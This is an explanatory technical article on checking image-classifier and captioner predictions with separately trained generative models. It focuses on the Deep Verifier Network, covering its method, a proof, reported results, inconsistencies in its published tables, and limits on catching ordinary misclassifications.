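# Using separately trained deep generative models to verify the predictions of discriminative networks

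## Why a trained classifier may need an outside check

Classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers, even when the input is meaningless, and this well-documented weakness is the reason for checking their predictions with a separate model. A classifier is one kind of discriminative network, a neural network that predicts an output y from an input x, such as the object in a photograph or the caption for a picture. A generative model describes how the data are distributed, and can produce new examples, score existing ones, or both. To use a generative model as a verifier, engineers train it separately on the same data and use it to check whether each new input fits the prediction made for it. The verifier accepts or flags the prediction but never changes the predictor. *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system for image classifiers and caption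 generators.

### How a classifier arrives at its confidence

A classifier with K possible labels computes K numbers for each input, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σᵣ exp(f_r(x))

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. These probabilities add up to 1 across the known labels, and none of them measures how plausible x is as an input. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including planes, cats, dogs and trucks. A CIFAR-10 classifier that receives a picture of a violin must still produce ten probabilities that add up to 1. Giving each class 10% would fairly represent the uncertainty, but ordinary training includes no violins, so nothing pushes the network towards that answer.

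The exponential function in the softmax makes an even split of probability among the labels unlikely. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal. If one of ten logits exceeds the other nine by 3, its label gets 69% of the probability, and a lead of 5 raises that to 94%. An input's chance resemblance to one class can be enough to produce such a lead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. It has learned only the features that separate the two, so an airplane that happens to share some of them may get a confident label.

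Classifiers can be confident about images unlike those they were trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured the average probability it gave its top label. This was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 82.5% on smoothed noise and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers.

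Hein and colleagues also proved that, in a large family of networks, confidence can get arbitrarily close to 100% as an input is scaled up. These networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. In that region the logits have the form α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, so the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α, and the probability of the leading label tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two labels have identical weights v_k in a region, which is true of practically any trained network.

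Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not strictly cover images, but in practice the limit gave little protection. Hein and colleagues scaled noise images until the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

One response is to repair the classifier. Hein and colleagues retrained theirs to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise and on the worst-case images near it. Average confidence on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten labels, without reducing accuracy. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, average confidence stayed at 0.764. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved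 that a specially designed extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. Both repairs require accessing and changing the network.

Trained classifiers can still be confident about images that look like noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. The resulting images still looked like noise, and they varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the image space. By the same measure, natural photographs of a single class vary along about 10 dimensions. Because every search began from noise, the higher figure partly reflects how little each image had to change before the network became confident, which is itself worrying. For the most robust of the 18 networks,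 the figure was still around 250.

### Three kinds of failure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Che and colleagues shrank the logo of the AAAI, an AI research association, to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on CIFAR-10 labelled it a plane with high confidence, although none of the dataset's ten labels was right. Other OOD inputs still fit the existing labels. For example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits may well label typed digits correctly.

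An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made the classifier GoogLeNet change its label from "panda" to "gibbon". Its confidence rose from 57.7% to 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture.

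Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and the 150,528 pixel values of a typical ImageNet input, the output rises by about 10.5, although no pixel has changed visibly. Salvatore and colleagues favour a geometric account, in which the images that a network confidently assigns to any class are spread so widely through the space of possible images that every picture lies close to some of them. Across their 18 networks, greater robustness was correlated with a smaller spread, but this does not establish the cause. They regard adversarial examples as an unsolved problem, and one of the stronger networks they examined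 resisted standard attacks on only 71% of CIFAR-10 test images.

The plainest failure is misclassification, a wrong prediction on an unaltered, in-distribution input. For example, a classifier might label a cat from CIFAR-10's test set "dog". Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.96% of test images, with an average confidence of 80% in the wrong labels.

These failures give a verifier different evidence of error. The logo is an improbable input, whatever label it gets. The altered panda still looks like a panda, so the image may seem ordinary and only the label "gibbon" looks wrong for it. The cat's predicted label may even seem plausible for the image if the animal is small, blurred or seen from behind.

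### What a generative model can report

Three families of deep generative model can provide an outside check, and they differ in what they can compute for a given image. The likelihood, a recurring quantity, is the probability density that a model assigns to an example. It is written p(x) for an input alone and p(x|y) for an input given a label. A model can estimate p(x|y) if it receives the label as an additional input.

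A variational autoencoder (VAE) joins two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a distribution q(z|x) over latent codes z, which are compact lists of numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training maximises the right-hand side of this inequality:

log p(x) ≥ E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is high when the decoder rebuilds x well from codes that the encoder proposes. The KL term measures how far the distribution of those codes is from a fixed, simple distribution p(z), usually a Gaussian. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, and equals it only if the encoder's distribution matches the true distribution of codes for that image. A VAE thus gives a verifier a bound on the likelihood and a reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

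A normalizing flow computes the likelihood exactly. It consists of an invertible network g that maps an image x to a point z with equally many dimensions, and training shapes g so that the points follow a simple distribution p_Z. The change-of-variables formula then gives

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The determinant corrects for stretching. If g doubles every number on a line, it spreads the points out to half their former density, so the density at x is twice the density at g(x). Exactness has a price: every layer must be invertible, which restricts the design. And because g runs backwards without loss, a flow rebuilds any input perfectly, logo or plane, which makes its reconstruction error useless as a signal.

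To train a diffusion model, a fixed process adds noise to images in many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse this a little at a time. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and applies the learned denoising repeatedly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) shows how this method connects to both VAEs and flows. Like a VAE, a diffusion model learns by optimizing a bound on the likelihood, in this case one made up of many small denoising objectives. Like a flow, it moves samples from noise to data along a smooth path, and following the density along that path gives a likelihood. A verifier can also use the model without computing a likelihood. It can add noise to an input and remove it again, or generate an image to fit the predicted label, and then compare the result with the original. This is slow because generation takes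 many denoising steps.

### Where the verifier sits

The classifier receives x and outputs a label ŷ. The verifier receives x, and usually ŷ, and computes a score s. If s reaches a threshold δ, the system uses the prediction; otherwise it flags the case. Hein and colleagues mention that a doctor can then review a doubtful diagnosis, and a self-driving car can fall back on other sensors. The score could also come from the classifier itself, for instance from its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the top label, or from the spread of answers under ensembles or dropout. This approach, called in-model uncertainty, is the main alternative to a separate verifier.

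Che and colleagues set the threshold δ so that 95% of held-out in-distribution images pass, which requires no examples of failure. Several rival detectors use sample out-of-distribution images for tuning, but developers seldom have representative ones before deployment.

Verification in this sense is a statistical judgement about one case at a time, whereas formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a specified set. Such a proof might show that changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 can't alter the label of a given image. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no harmful change of that size exists. Nobody can try every change, so in practice they run a set of strong attacks and count the images whose labels survive. This count gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may still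 succeed. A proof would settle the matter for the image it covers, but in 2018 Hein and colleagues judged that the available methods gave reasonable guarantees only for small networks. Even a proof of stability wouldn't reveal the mistake with the logo, because a network can label it a plane and keep doing so under every small change. A generative verifier might catch that mistake, but it can't guarantee that it will.

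### Measuring a verifier

Suppose a verifier scores ten predictions, six of them good and four bad, with higher scores for a better fit.

| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | good | good | good | good | bad | good | good | bad | bad | bad |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random good case scores above a random bad one. Six good and four bad cases make 24 pairs. The good case scores higher in all but two of them, where the bad case with score 6 is paired with the good cases with scores 5 and 4. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

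The other two measures set the threshold to accept 95% of good cases. With only six good cases, it has to accept all of them, because five out of six is 83%. The threshold therefore drops to 4, which lets through one of the four bad cases. FPR@95, the share of bad cases wrongly accepted, is 25%. TNR@95, the share correctly flagged, is 75%, and the two always add up to 100%.

A single odd case can make FPR@95 very poor while AUROC stays fairly high. If the good prediction with score 4 had scored 0, the AUROC would fall to 19/24, or 79%, but FPR@95 would rise to 100% because the threshold would have to accept every prediction. Real detectors show similar gaps. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC was 85%, yet FPR@95 was 78%.

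None of these measures depends on how common failures are, but the share of false alarms among the flagged cases people review does. If 1% of 10,000 predictions are wrong, a verifier with a TNR@95 of 95% flags 95 of the 100 wrong predictions and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so about five in every six flagged cases are false alarms. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the proportion of bad cases.

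## Checking a prediction by the likelihood of the input given the predicted label

One way to check a classifier's prediction is to estimate how probable the input image would be among images with the predicted label. The Deep Verifier Network (DVN), developed by Che and colleagues, estimates this probability as p(x|y), where x is the image and y is the predicted label, and flags the prediction if the estimate is too low.

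The label helps most in cases like the altered panda. A model of p(x) covers images of every class, so it is unlikely to give the photograph a low score, but the photograph is very improbable given the label "gibbon". Che and colleagues also argue that p(x|y) should be easier to learn than p(x), because images of a single class vary less than images of all classes together.

A precursor of this idea appeared in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), which proposed rejecting an input when a generative model gives a low joint density to the input and another classifier's label for it. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that a classifier calls it a dog, a perfect generative model should give that pair an unusually low density, unless the image is ambiguous. This exception matters because many ordinary mistakes involve ambiguous images.

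### How a Deep Verifier Network computes its score

The DVN is a conditional VAE, which means that its decoder p(x|z,y) receives a label y as well as a latent code z, here a list of 128 numbers. During training y is the true label, and in use it is the classifier's prediction. Training maximises the usual VAE bound, with the label added:

log p(x|y) ≥ E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z,y)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Che and colleagues do not give the encoder the label, because the label may be wrong when the method is used, and a wrong label could distort the code.

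A code z of 128 numbers has enough room to record that the picture shows a cat. If the code records this, the decoder can rebuild the cat without using the label y, and do it equally well when the label is "dog". The score then in effect estimates p(x) instead of p(x|y). The DVN therefore includes a penalty on the mutual information between z and y, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero only if they are independent. If the penalty works, the code can still carry the pose and the background, but the class has to come from the label. Given the cat's code and the label "dog", the decoder should draw a dog in roughly the cat's pose, which will match the original badly.

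Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so an additional network T estimates it. T receives pairs of codes and labels. In some of them the code and label come from the same image, and in others they come from different images at random. T learns to output high numbers for matched pairs and low numbers for random ones, which maximises this quantity:

Î(z,y) = E_matched[−s(−T(z,y))] − E_random[s(T(z,y))], where s(t) = log(1 + eᵗ)

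If the codes reveal nothing about the labels, matched and random pairs look alike. T can then do no better than output 0 for every pair, and Î equals −2 log 2, or about −1.39. If T can separate the pairs perfectly, Î approaches 0. The encoder learns to push Î down while T learns to push it up, and the complete loss for the encoder and decoder is

L = −E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z,y)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + λ·Î(z,y)

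where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The paper also prints a version with a minus sign before the penalty, which must be a slip, since it would reward the encoder for revealing the label. Even with the correct sign, a low Î shows only that T found no dependence. A more capable network might have found some.

After training, the verifier needs a likelihood for each new image and its predicted label. In principle this is an average over all codes of how well the decoder explains the image. Almost all codes are irrelevant to any given image, so random draws would waste most of the effort. The DVN instead draws 100 codes z₁, …, z₁₀₀ from the encoder's distribution for the image, and corrects for having chosen them that way:

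L₁₀₀(x|y) = log [ (1/100) Σᵢ p*(zᵢ) · p(x|zᵢ,y) / q(zᵢ|x) ]

A term in this sum is large if zᵢ is a common code and the image can be reconstructed well from zᵢ and the label y. Dividing by q(zᵢ|x) corrects for the encoder sampling some codes more often than others. The estimate is on average below log p(x|y) and approaches it as the number of codes grows.

The factor p*(z) stands for how common a code is. An ordinary VAE would use the Gaussian p(z) here. But the decoder learned from the codes that the encoder actually produced for the training images, and their overall distribution q(z) can be very different from a Gaussian. Che and colleagues therefore use q(z), for which there is no simple formula, and estimate it with another network, D. This discriminator learns to tell Gaussian samples from real codes. A perfectly trained one would output

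D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)), which rearranges to q(z) = p(z) · (1 − D(z)) / D(z)

If D(z) is 0.2, for example, the code is four times as common among encoded images as it would be under the Gaussian.

The threshold δ comes from in-distribution images alone. No step depends on the classifier, so the same DVN can check another classifier with the same labels without retraining.

### Why a bad input should get a low score

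Che and colleagues give an intuitive argument. Suppose that a classifier labels the shrunken AAAI logo "plane". The encoder was not trained on logos, so its output could be almost anything. If the code is rare among the training images, q(z) is small, which makes the score low. If the code is common, the decoder should generate a typical plane, because it was trained on similar codes with that label. A plane looks nothing like the logo, so the score is again low.

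The second case relies on the penalty. If codes and labels are independent, every common code occurs with every label during training. Without the penalty, a code typical of cats might occur only with the label "cat", and nobody could predict what the decoder would produce from that code and the label "plane".

*Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, provides some outside evidence for the first case. It found that OOD inputs mostly fall in "holes", the empty regions of a VAE's latent space, and that adversarial examples behave similarly. The second case is less certain because autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar images well.

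Che and colleagues also prove that under ideal conditions the score is exactly the right quantity. Let p_d be the true distribution of labelled images, and let q be the joint distribution that results from drawing a labelled image and encoding it, so that q(x,y,z) = p_d(x,y)·q(z|x). The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Codes and labels are independent, so q(z|y) = q(z).
- The decoder is perfect, so p(x|z,y) = q(x|z,y).

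The average of p(x|z,y) over codes drawn from q(z) therefore equals p_d(x|y), the true likelihood of the image given the label.

1. Written out, the average is ∫ q(z)·p(x|z,y) dz.
2. Because the decoder is perfect, this equals ∫ q(z)·q(x|z,y) dz.
3. Because codes and labels are independent, q(z) can be replaced by q(z|y), which gives ∫ q(z|y)·q(x|z,y) dz.
4. The product inside the integral is q(x,z|y), and integrating over z leaves q(x|y).
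5. Encoding an image doesn't change how often it occurs with its label, so q(x|y) = p_d(x|y).

The quality of the encoder doesn't matter. An encoder that gives every image the same code satisfies the first assumption, since a constant contains no information about the label. The decoder must then model everything about a class by itself, so the argument depends entirely on the assumption that the decoder is perfect.

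That assumption has to hold for every possible image, including those unlike the training data, and training can't ensure this. The loss penalises a decoder for giving low density to training images. Giving some density to logos increases the loss only by leaving less for the training images, and that reduction may be tiny. A decoder could therefore model planes almost perfectly and still give a logo enough density to pass the check. Some generative models do assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to their own training data. The theorem shows that the DVN has the right objective, but experiments are needed to find out how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

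### The reported results

Che and colleagues compared the DVN with two methods that use the classifier itself. ODIN slightly adjusts the input before computing the softmax confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the other method in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It fits a Gaussian to the classifier's internal features for each class and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest class, accounting for the spread of the features.

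The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10. The OOD images come from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The MSP row is from Lee and colleagues, who used the same architecture and datasets.

| Method | TNR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.4 | 99.1 |
| DVN | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| DVN with uncorrected Gaussian prior | 95.3 | 96.7 |
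| DVN with label also given to the encoder | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| DVN without the mutual-information penalty | 62.6 | 84.7 |
| PixelCNN in place of the VAE | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| Glow in place of the VAE | 97.3 | 98.5 |

The DVN's AUROC is much higher than that of MSP but only slightly higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance. Its main practical advantage is that it is supposed to need no OOD images, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned their Mahalanobis method on 1,000 images from each pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets. The DVN's reported lead is larger on CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the OOD data, its TNR@95 was 98.5%, compared with 91.9% for the Mahalanobis distance.

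The penalty matters more than any other component. Without it, AUROC falls to 84.7%, below MSP's 89.9%, although TNR@95 is still higher than MSP's. This fits the worry that a decoder will ignore the label unless training prevents it.

The last two rows replace the VAE with PixelCNN, which predicts an image's pixels one after another and multiplies their probabilities, and Glow, a normalizing flow. Both did slightly worse than the DVN on every pair of datasets, though they had no latent code to separate from the label.

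Che and colleagues also say that the DVN preserves the classifier's accuracy. They report a CIFAR-10 test error of 4.51% with the DVN and 4.81% with the two rival methods, which they say change the inputs or the model. This advantage is doubtful because Lee and colleagues designed their score to work with any trained classifier without retraining, and a system could take the label from the original image and use the adjusted image only for the score.

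#### Adversarial examples

The adversarial tests measured how well each method separated ordinary test images from images altered by DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner (CW) or the basic iterative method (BIM), three established attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the DVN's AUROC was 95.5% for DeepFool, 99.5% for CW and 99.6% for BIM. The Mahalanobis distance, tuned on examples from a simpler attack, reached 78.1%, 93.9% and 98.9%. When Lee and colleagues tuned it on DeepFool examples, it reached 91.6% on that attack, still below the DVN. Across all the networks and datasets, the DVN's lowest AUROC was 95.5%. None of these attacks was designed to evade the verifier.

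High detection rates are not a guarantee, even when the generative model is excellent. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves this with an artificial dataset of two classes. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between distances 1 and 1 + Δ from the centre of the space, and the rest lies inside the ball of radius 1. Most of class 1 lies much further out, with an even smaller share inside the ball. The model is perfect for class 1, and its only simplification for class 0 is to spread the density evenly over the shell and the ball together.

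In many dimensions this simplification barely changes the distribution, because nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. With 3,072 dimensions and Δ = 0.01, the inner ball holds less than one ten-trillionth of the total volume. The model therefore assigns almost no class 0 density to the inner ball and labels points there as class 1, although most of them belong to class 0. An attacker can take a class 0 point from the shell, move it inwards by at most Δ, and obtain a confident wrong label. The move raises the likelihood, so no threshold catches it, and a verifier built on the model would approve the wrong label. Nearly half of all data points are open to this attack, even when the model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution by KL divergence, the standard measure of distance between distributions.

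The example is contrived, and Fetaya and colleagues note that it depends on the geometry of the data. It rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often real images allow such an attack.

#### Captions

The DVN can also check captions, because it can condition on a caption instead of a class label. Che and colleagues trained one caption generator on Oxford-102 (8,189 photographs of flowers) and another on CUB-200 (11,788 photographs of birds). Each photograph comes with ten captions. A text network turned each caption into a list of 128 numbers, which replaced the label y.

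The verifier then had to distinguish held-out flower or bird images from OOD images. For the flower captioner, AUROC was 72.3% against birds, 71.8% against LSUN scenes and 74.4% against everyday COCO photographs. For the bird captioner, it was 68.4% against flowers, 65.4% against LSUN and 60.7% against COCO. TNR@95 was between 35% and 56%. These results are far weaker than those for classifiers. The experiment also did not test whether the verifier catches a wrong caption for an ordinary flower or bird, which is the error a user of a captioner would most often want to catch.

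### Inconsistencies in the tables

Several of the published numbers conflict with the description of the method or with each other. The main table has two halves, a layout Che and colleagues adopted from Lee and colleagues. The first half reports results for methods tuned on sample images from the OOD dataset being tested, and the second for methods tuned on adversarial examples, because real OOD images may be unavailable. Both halves use the same final test.

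MSP has no settings to tune, and Lee and colleagues report the same numbers for it in both halves. The DVN's results should also match, because its only tuned setting is reportedly the threshold, which is chosen using in-distribution images and doesn't affect AUROC. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, the DVN's AUROC is 98.8% in the first half and 86.3% in the second. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it is 99.2% and 96.1%.

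Something other than the threshold must have changed, perhaps the weight λ of the penalty or the length of training. Chance differences between training runs might explain a point or two, but are unlikely to explain twelve. If someone used OOD images to choose the settings behind the first half, the second half is the better guide to what a developer without such images can expect. The second half's results on CIFAR-100 against SVHN are much less dramatic: 86.3% for the DVN, 84.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 79.5% for MSP.

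A second problem concerns verification accuracy, the highest share of cases that a verifier sorts correctly at any threshold. For a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against LSUN, Che and colleagues report a verification accuracy of 99.9% and a TNR@95 of 93.7%. Both test sets contain 10,000 images, so half the cases are good and half bad. If only 0.1% of all cases are errors, the verifier accepts at most 0.2% of the bad cases and at least 99.8% of the good ones. Raising the threshold until only 95% of good cases pass can't let in more bad cases, so TNR@95 would have to be at least 99.8%, rather than the reported 93.7%.

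The calculation also works in reverse. If TNR@95 is 93.7%, any threshold that accepts at least 95% of good cases also accepts at least 6.3% of bad ones, and any stricter threshold flags more than 5% of good cases. With equal numbers of good and bad cases, at least 2.5% of all decisions are therefore wrong, so verification accuracy can't exceed 97.5%. The reported TNR@95 and accuracy could both be right only if one of the groups made up at most a few per cent of the test. The accuracy figure is more likely to be wrong, because it would also require an AUROC of at least 99.6%, and the reported AUROC is 98.2%.

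Three other CIFAR-100 rows are inconsistent in the opposite direction, with verification accuracy too low for the reported TNR@95. With a ResNet and SVHN, TNR@95 is 98.5% but verification accuracy is only 94.8%. The threshold used for TNR@95 classifies 95% of good cases and 98.5% of bad ones correctly, so its accuracy is at least 95% whatever the mix. Verification accuracy uses the best threshold, so it can't be lower than that. The same problem occurs for DenseNet with SVHN (95.2% and 93.4%) and for ResNet with TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken everyday photographs (97.2% and 94.3%). Lee and colleagues' figures for their own method in these rows are consistent.

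The DVN paper's tables also contain copying errors. For ODIN tuned on adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues reported a TNR@95 of 69.6% on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, but the DVN table lists 96.6%. In the adversarial results for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis scores for DeepFool and CW are swapped. Neither error favours the DVN overall, and the first makes ODIN look better than it was.

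The results for Glow are harder to explain. Che and colleagues write that Glow tended to give OOD images higher likelihoods in their experiments. A verifier that flags low likelihoods would then do worse than guessing, with an AUROC below 50%. But their Glow-based verifier scored at least 84.7% on every pair of image datasets. They may have meant a Glow model without labels, but labels only slightly affect the likelihood of such models.

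The exact figures and small differences between methods therefore deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiments, though none of this proves that the method fails. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in May 2021, and no other group seems to have published a replication since.

### Why an ordinary mistake may pass

Che and colleagues present p(x|y) as a single score for OOD inputs, adversarial examples and misclassifications. Their tables cover the first two, and do not test misclassifications separately. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect trouble with them. It splits the score into three parts:

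log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the generative model implies for the label, which may differ from the classifier's confidence. The first term contains the evidence about the label, the second depends only on the image, and the last depends only on how common the label is. With ten equally common classes, the last term adds the same 2.3 to every score and makes no difference.

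For images, the second term varies widely. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values. Researchers often express its likelihood in bits per value, roughly the storage each value would take if the model were used to compress the image. An image of a plane against a clear sky takes less storage than one of a truck in a busy street. A difference of just 0.1 bits per value adds up to 307 bits for the whole image, or about 213 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. By comparison, if p(y|x) falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the score falls by log 99, or about 4.6 nats.

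Suppose a classifier labels the truck correctly but calls the plane a bird. Under the generative model, "truck" has a probability of 99% for the first image, and "bird" has a probability of 1% for the second. The wrong label lowers the plane's score by 4.6 nats, but its clear sky raises it by 213, so the plane still scores about 208 nats higher than the truck. Any threshold that accepts the truck therefore also accepts the mislabeled plane. Comparing the likelihoods of the same image under different labels would remove the effect of the sky, but the DVN applies its threshold to a single raw score.

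The likelihoods that real models assign to images vary by more than 0.1 bits per value. Fetaya and colleagues trained conditional versions of Glow on CIFAR-10, and their more accurate models needed about 3.5 bits per value on average. But 21.4% of ordinary test images needed more than 4 bits, so their log-likelihoods were roughly 1,000 nats or more below the average. The DVN's scores are on a similar scale, since Che and colleagues plot thresholds from 0 to 5,000 nats.

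Fetaya and colleagues also calculated how much the label must affect the likelihood for good classification. To give one of ten labels a probability of 99.999%, a model needs to score it about 14 nats above each of the others. (They put the figure at about 6, which is correct for base-10 logarithms.) A difference of 14 nats is tiny next to variation in the hundreds or thousands. When they scored test images with the correct label and then with the most probable wrong one, the difference was too small for wrongly labelled images to stand out. They saw similar behaviour in a PixelCNN-type model, so the problem isn't specific to flows.

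Ordinary training does little to strengthen the label's influence. A model that ignores ten equally common labels loses only log 10, or 2.3 nats, of log-likelihood per image. As a result, the simplest conditional flow in the experiments classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding a reward for correct classification raised this to 83.2% but made the average image slightly less likely, at 3.54 bits per value instead of 3.47.

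The same kind of model did much better on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on black backgrounds. There the label determines most of the pixels, whereas the label "cat" leaves open the animal's position, its colour and everything behind it. Fetaya and colleagues tested this explanation by blending pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two originals, as it should. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs, and all of them passed the detection threshold. They then replaced the black MNIST backgrounds with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods now showed the same fault as on CIFAR-10, so detail unrelated to the class was enough to cause the problem.

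*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) trained a PixelCNN on CIFAR-100 images and compared the likelihoods of test images that a classifier got right with those it got wrong. The two distributions were almost indistinguishable. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00009), as even slight differences can be with thousands of images, but it was too small to identify mistakes reliably. A simple density model of the classifier's internal features separated the two groups better. The PixelCNN estimated p(x) without labels, so the experiment does not test the DVN itself, but it does show that the largest term in the DVN's score carries little information about whether a prediction is correct.

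The best defence of the DVN is that its penalty gives the label unusual influence. The penalty is meant to keep the code from revealing the class, so a wrong label should spoil the reconstruction much more than it would in Glow. The adversarial results support this. A faint perturbation should change log p(x) only slightly, so an AUROC above 95% suggests that a wrong label can outweigh the ordinary variation between images. This is possible because log p(y|x) has no lower limit. To cancel an advantage of 213 nats, the model would have to give the label a probability of about 10⁻⁹², which a good model might do for a clear photograph of a panda labelled "gibbon".

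When a classifier calls a small or blurred cat a dog, the wrong label can lower the score by only a few nats, because a good generative model should give "dog" a substantial probability for such an image. Better training wouldn't change this, because in the ideal case covered by the theorem, the score equals the true p(x|y), to which Bayes' rule applies exactly. The DVN might still catch mistakes on images that are clear to a person, but showing this would require scoring correct and incorrect predictions separately.

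The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution test images, also limits how many of the classifier's errors the verifier can catch. Che and colleagues count every in-distribution test image as a good case, including those the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-100, their DenseNet misclassifies 22.27% of the test images, but the threshold flags only 5% of all test images. Even if every flagged image were misclassified, the verifier would catch fewer than a quarter of the errors.

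## Scoring the input and the prediction together

A plausible wrong label may lower an image's likelihood too little to be detected, but predictors in science usually output much more than a label. A humidity forecaster, for example, takes a map of current humidity and returns a map of the same size for 12 hours later. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) proposed a verifier for such regression tasks, in which the output is a set of quantities. The verifier estimates the joint likelihood p(x,y), which measures how probable the input and output are as a pair.

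Raonić and colleagues train a diffusion model on the pairs (x,y) in the training data, without involving the predictor. For a new input x, the predictor computes an output ŷ, and the diffusion model estimates log p(x,ŷ). They call this estimate a certificate, although it is a statistical score and not a proof.

### Computing the joint likelihood

The method joins x and ŷ into one long list of numbers, z. As noise gradually blurs the training data, their density at time t is p_t(z), and the diffusion model learns the score function s(z,t) = ∇ log p_t(z), which points in the direction where this density rises fastest. The probability-flow equation uses the score function to move points smoothly from data to noise, without any randomness:

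dz/dt = −½ σ_t² s(z,t)

Here σ_t sets how quickly the noise grows. The minus sign moves points away from dense regions, so they spread out until they form a wide Gaussian cloud, whose density is easy to compute. The likelihood of the original point is the density at the end of its path, corrected for the spreading along the way:

log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) − ∫₀ᵀ ½ σ_t² ∇·s(z(t),t) dt

The divergence ∇·s is the sum of the rates at which each component of s changes along its own coordinate. Around a peak in the density, s points inwards from every side, so the divergence is negative and subtracting it raises the likelihood. Suppose the data are single numbers with a variance of 1, and the noise raises the variance to 100. The points end up ten times as far apart, and the integral adds ½ log 100, or 2.3 nats, to the log-density, which makes the density at the start ten times the density at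 the end. In a normalizing flow, the log-determinant accounts for this change in density.

Computing the divergence exactly would require a separate derivative for each of thousands of coordinates, so Raonić and colleagues estimate it with 32 random vectors. They also cover the whole path in one numerical solver step. The resulting likelihoods are rough, but verification only requires them to rank cases well, and using 2 random vectors instead of 32 hardly changed the AUROC in the one experiment that tested this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) later used probability-flow paths to measure how typical a molecular complex is of the training data.

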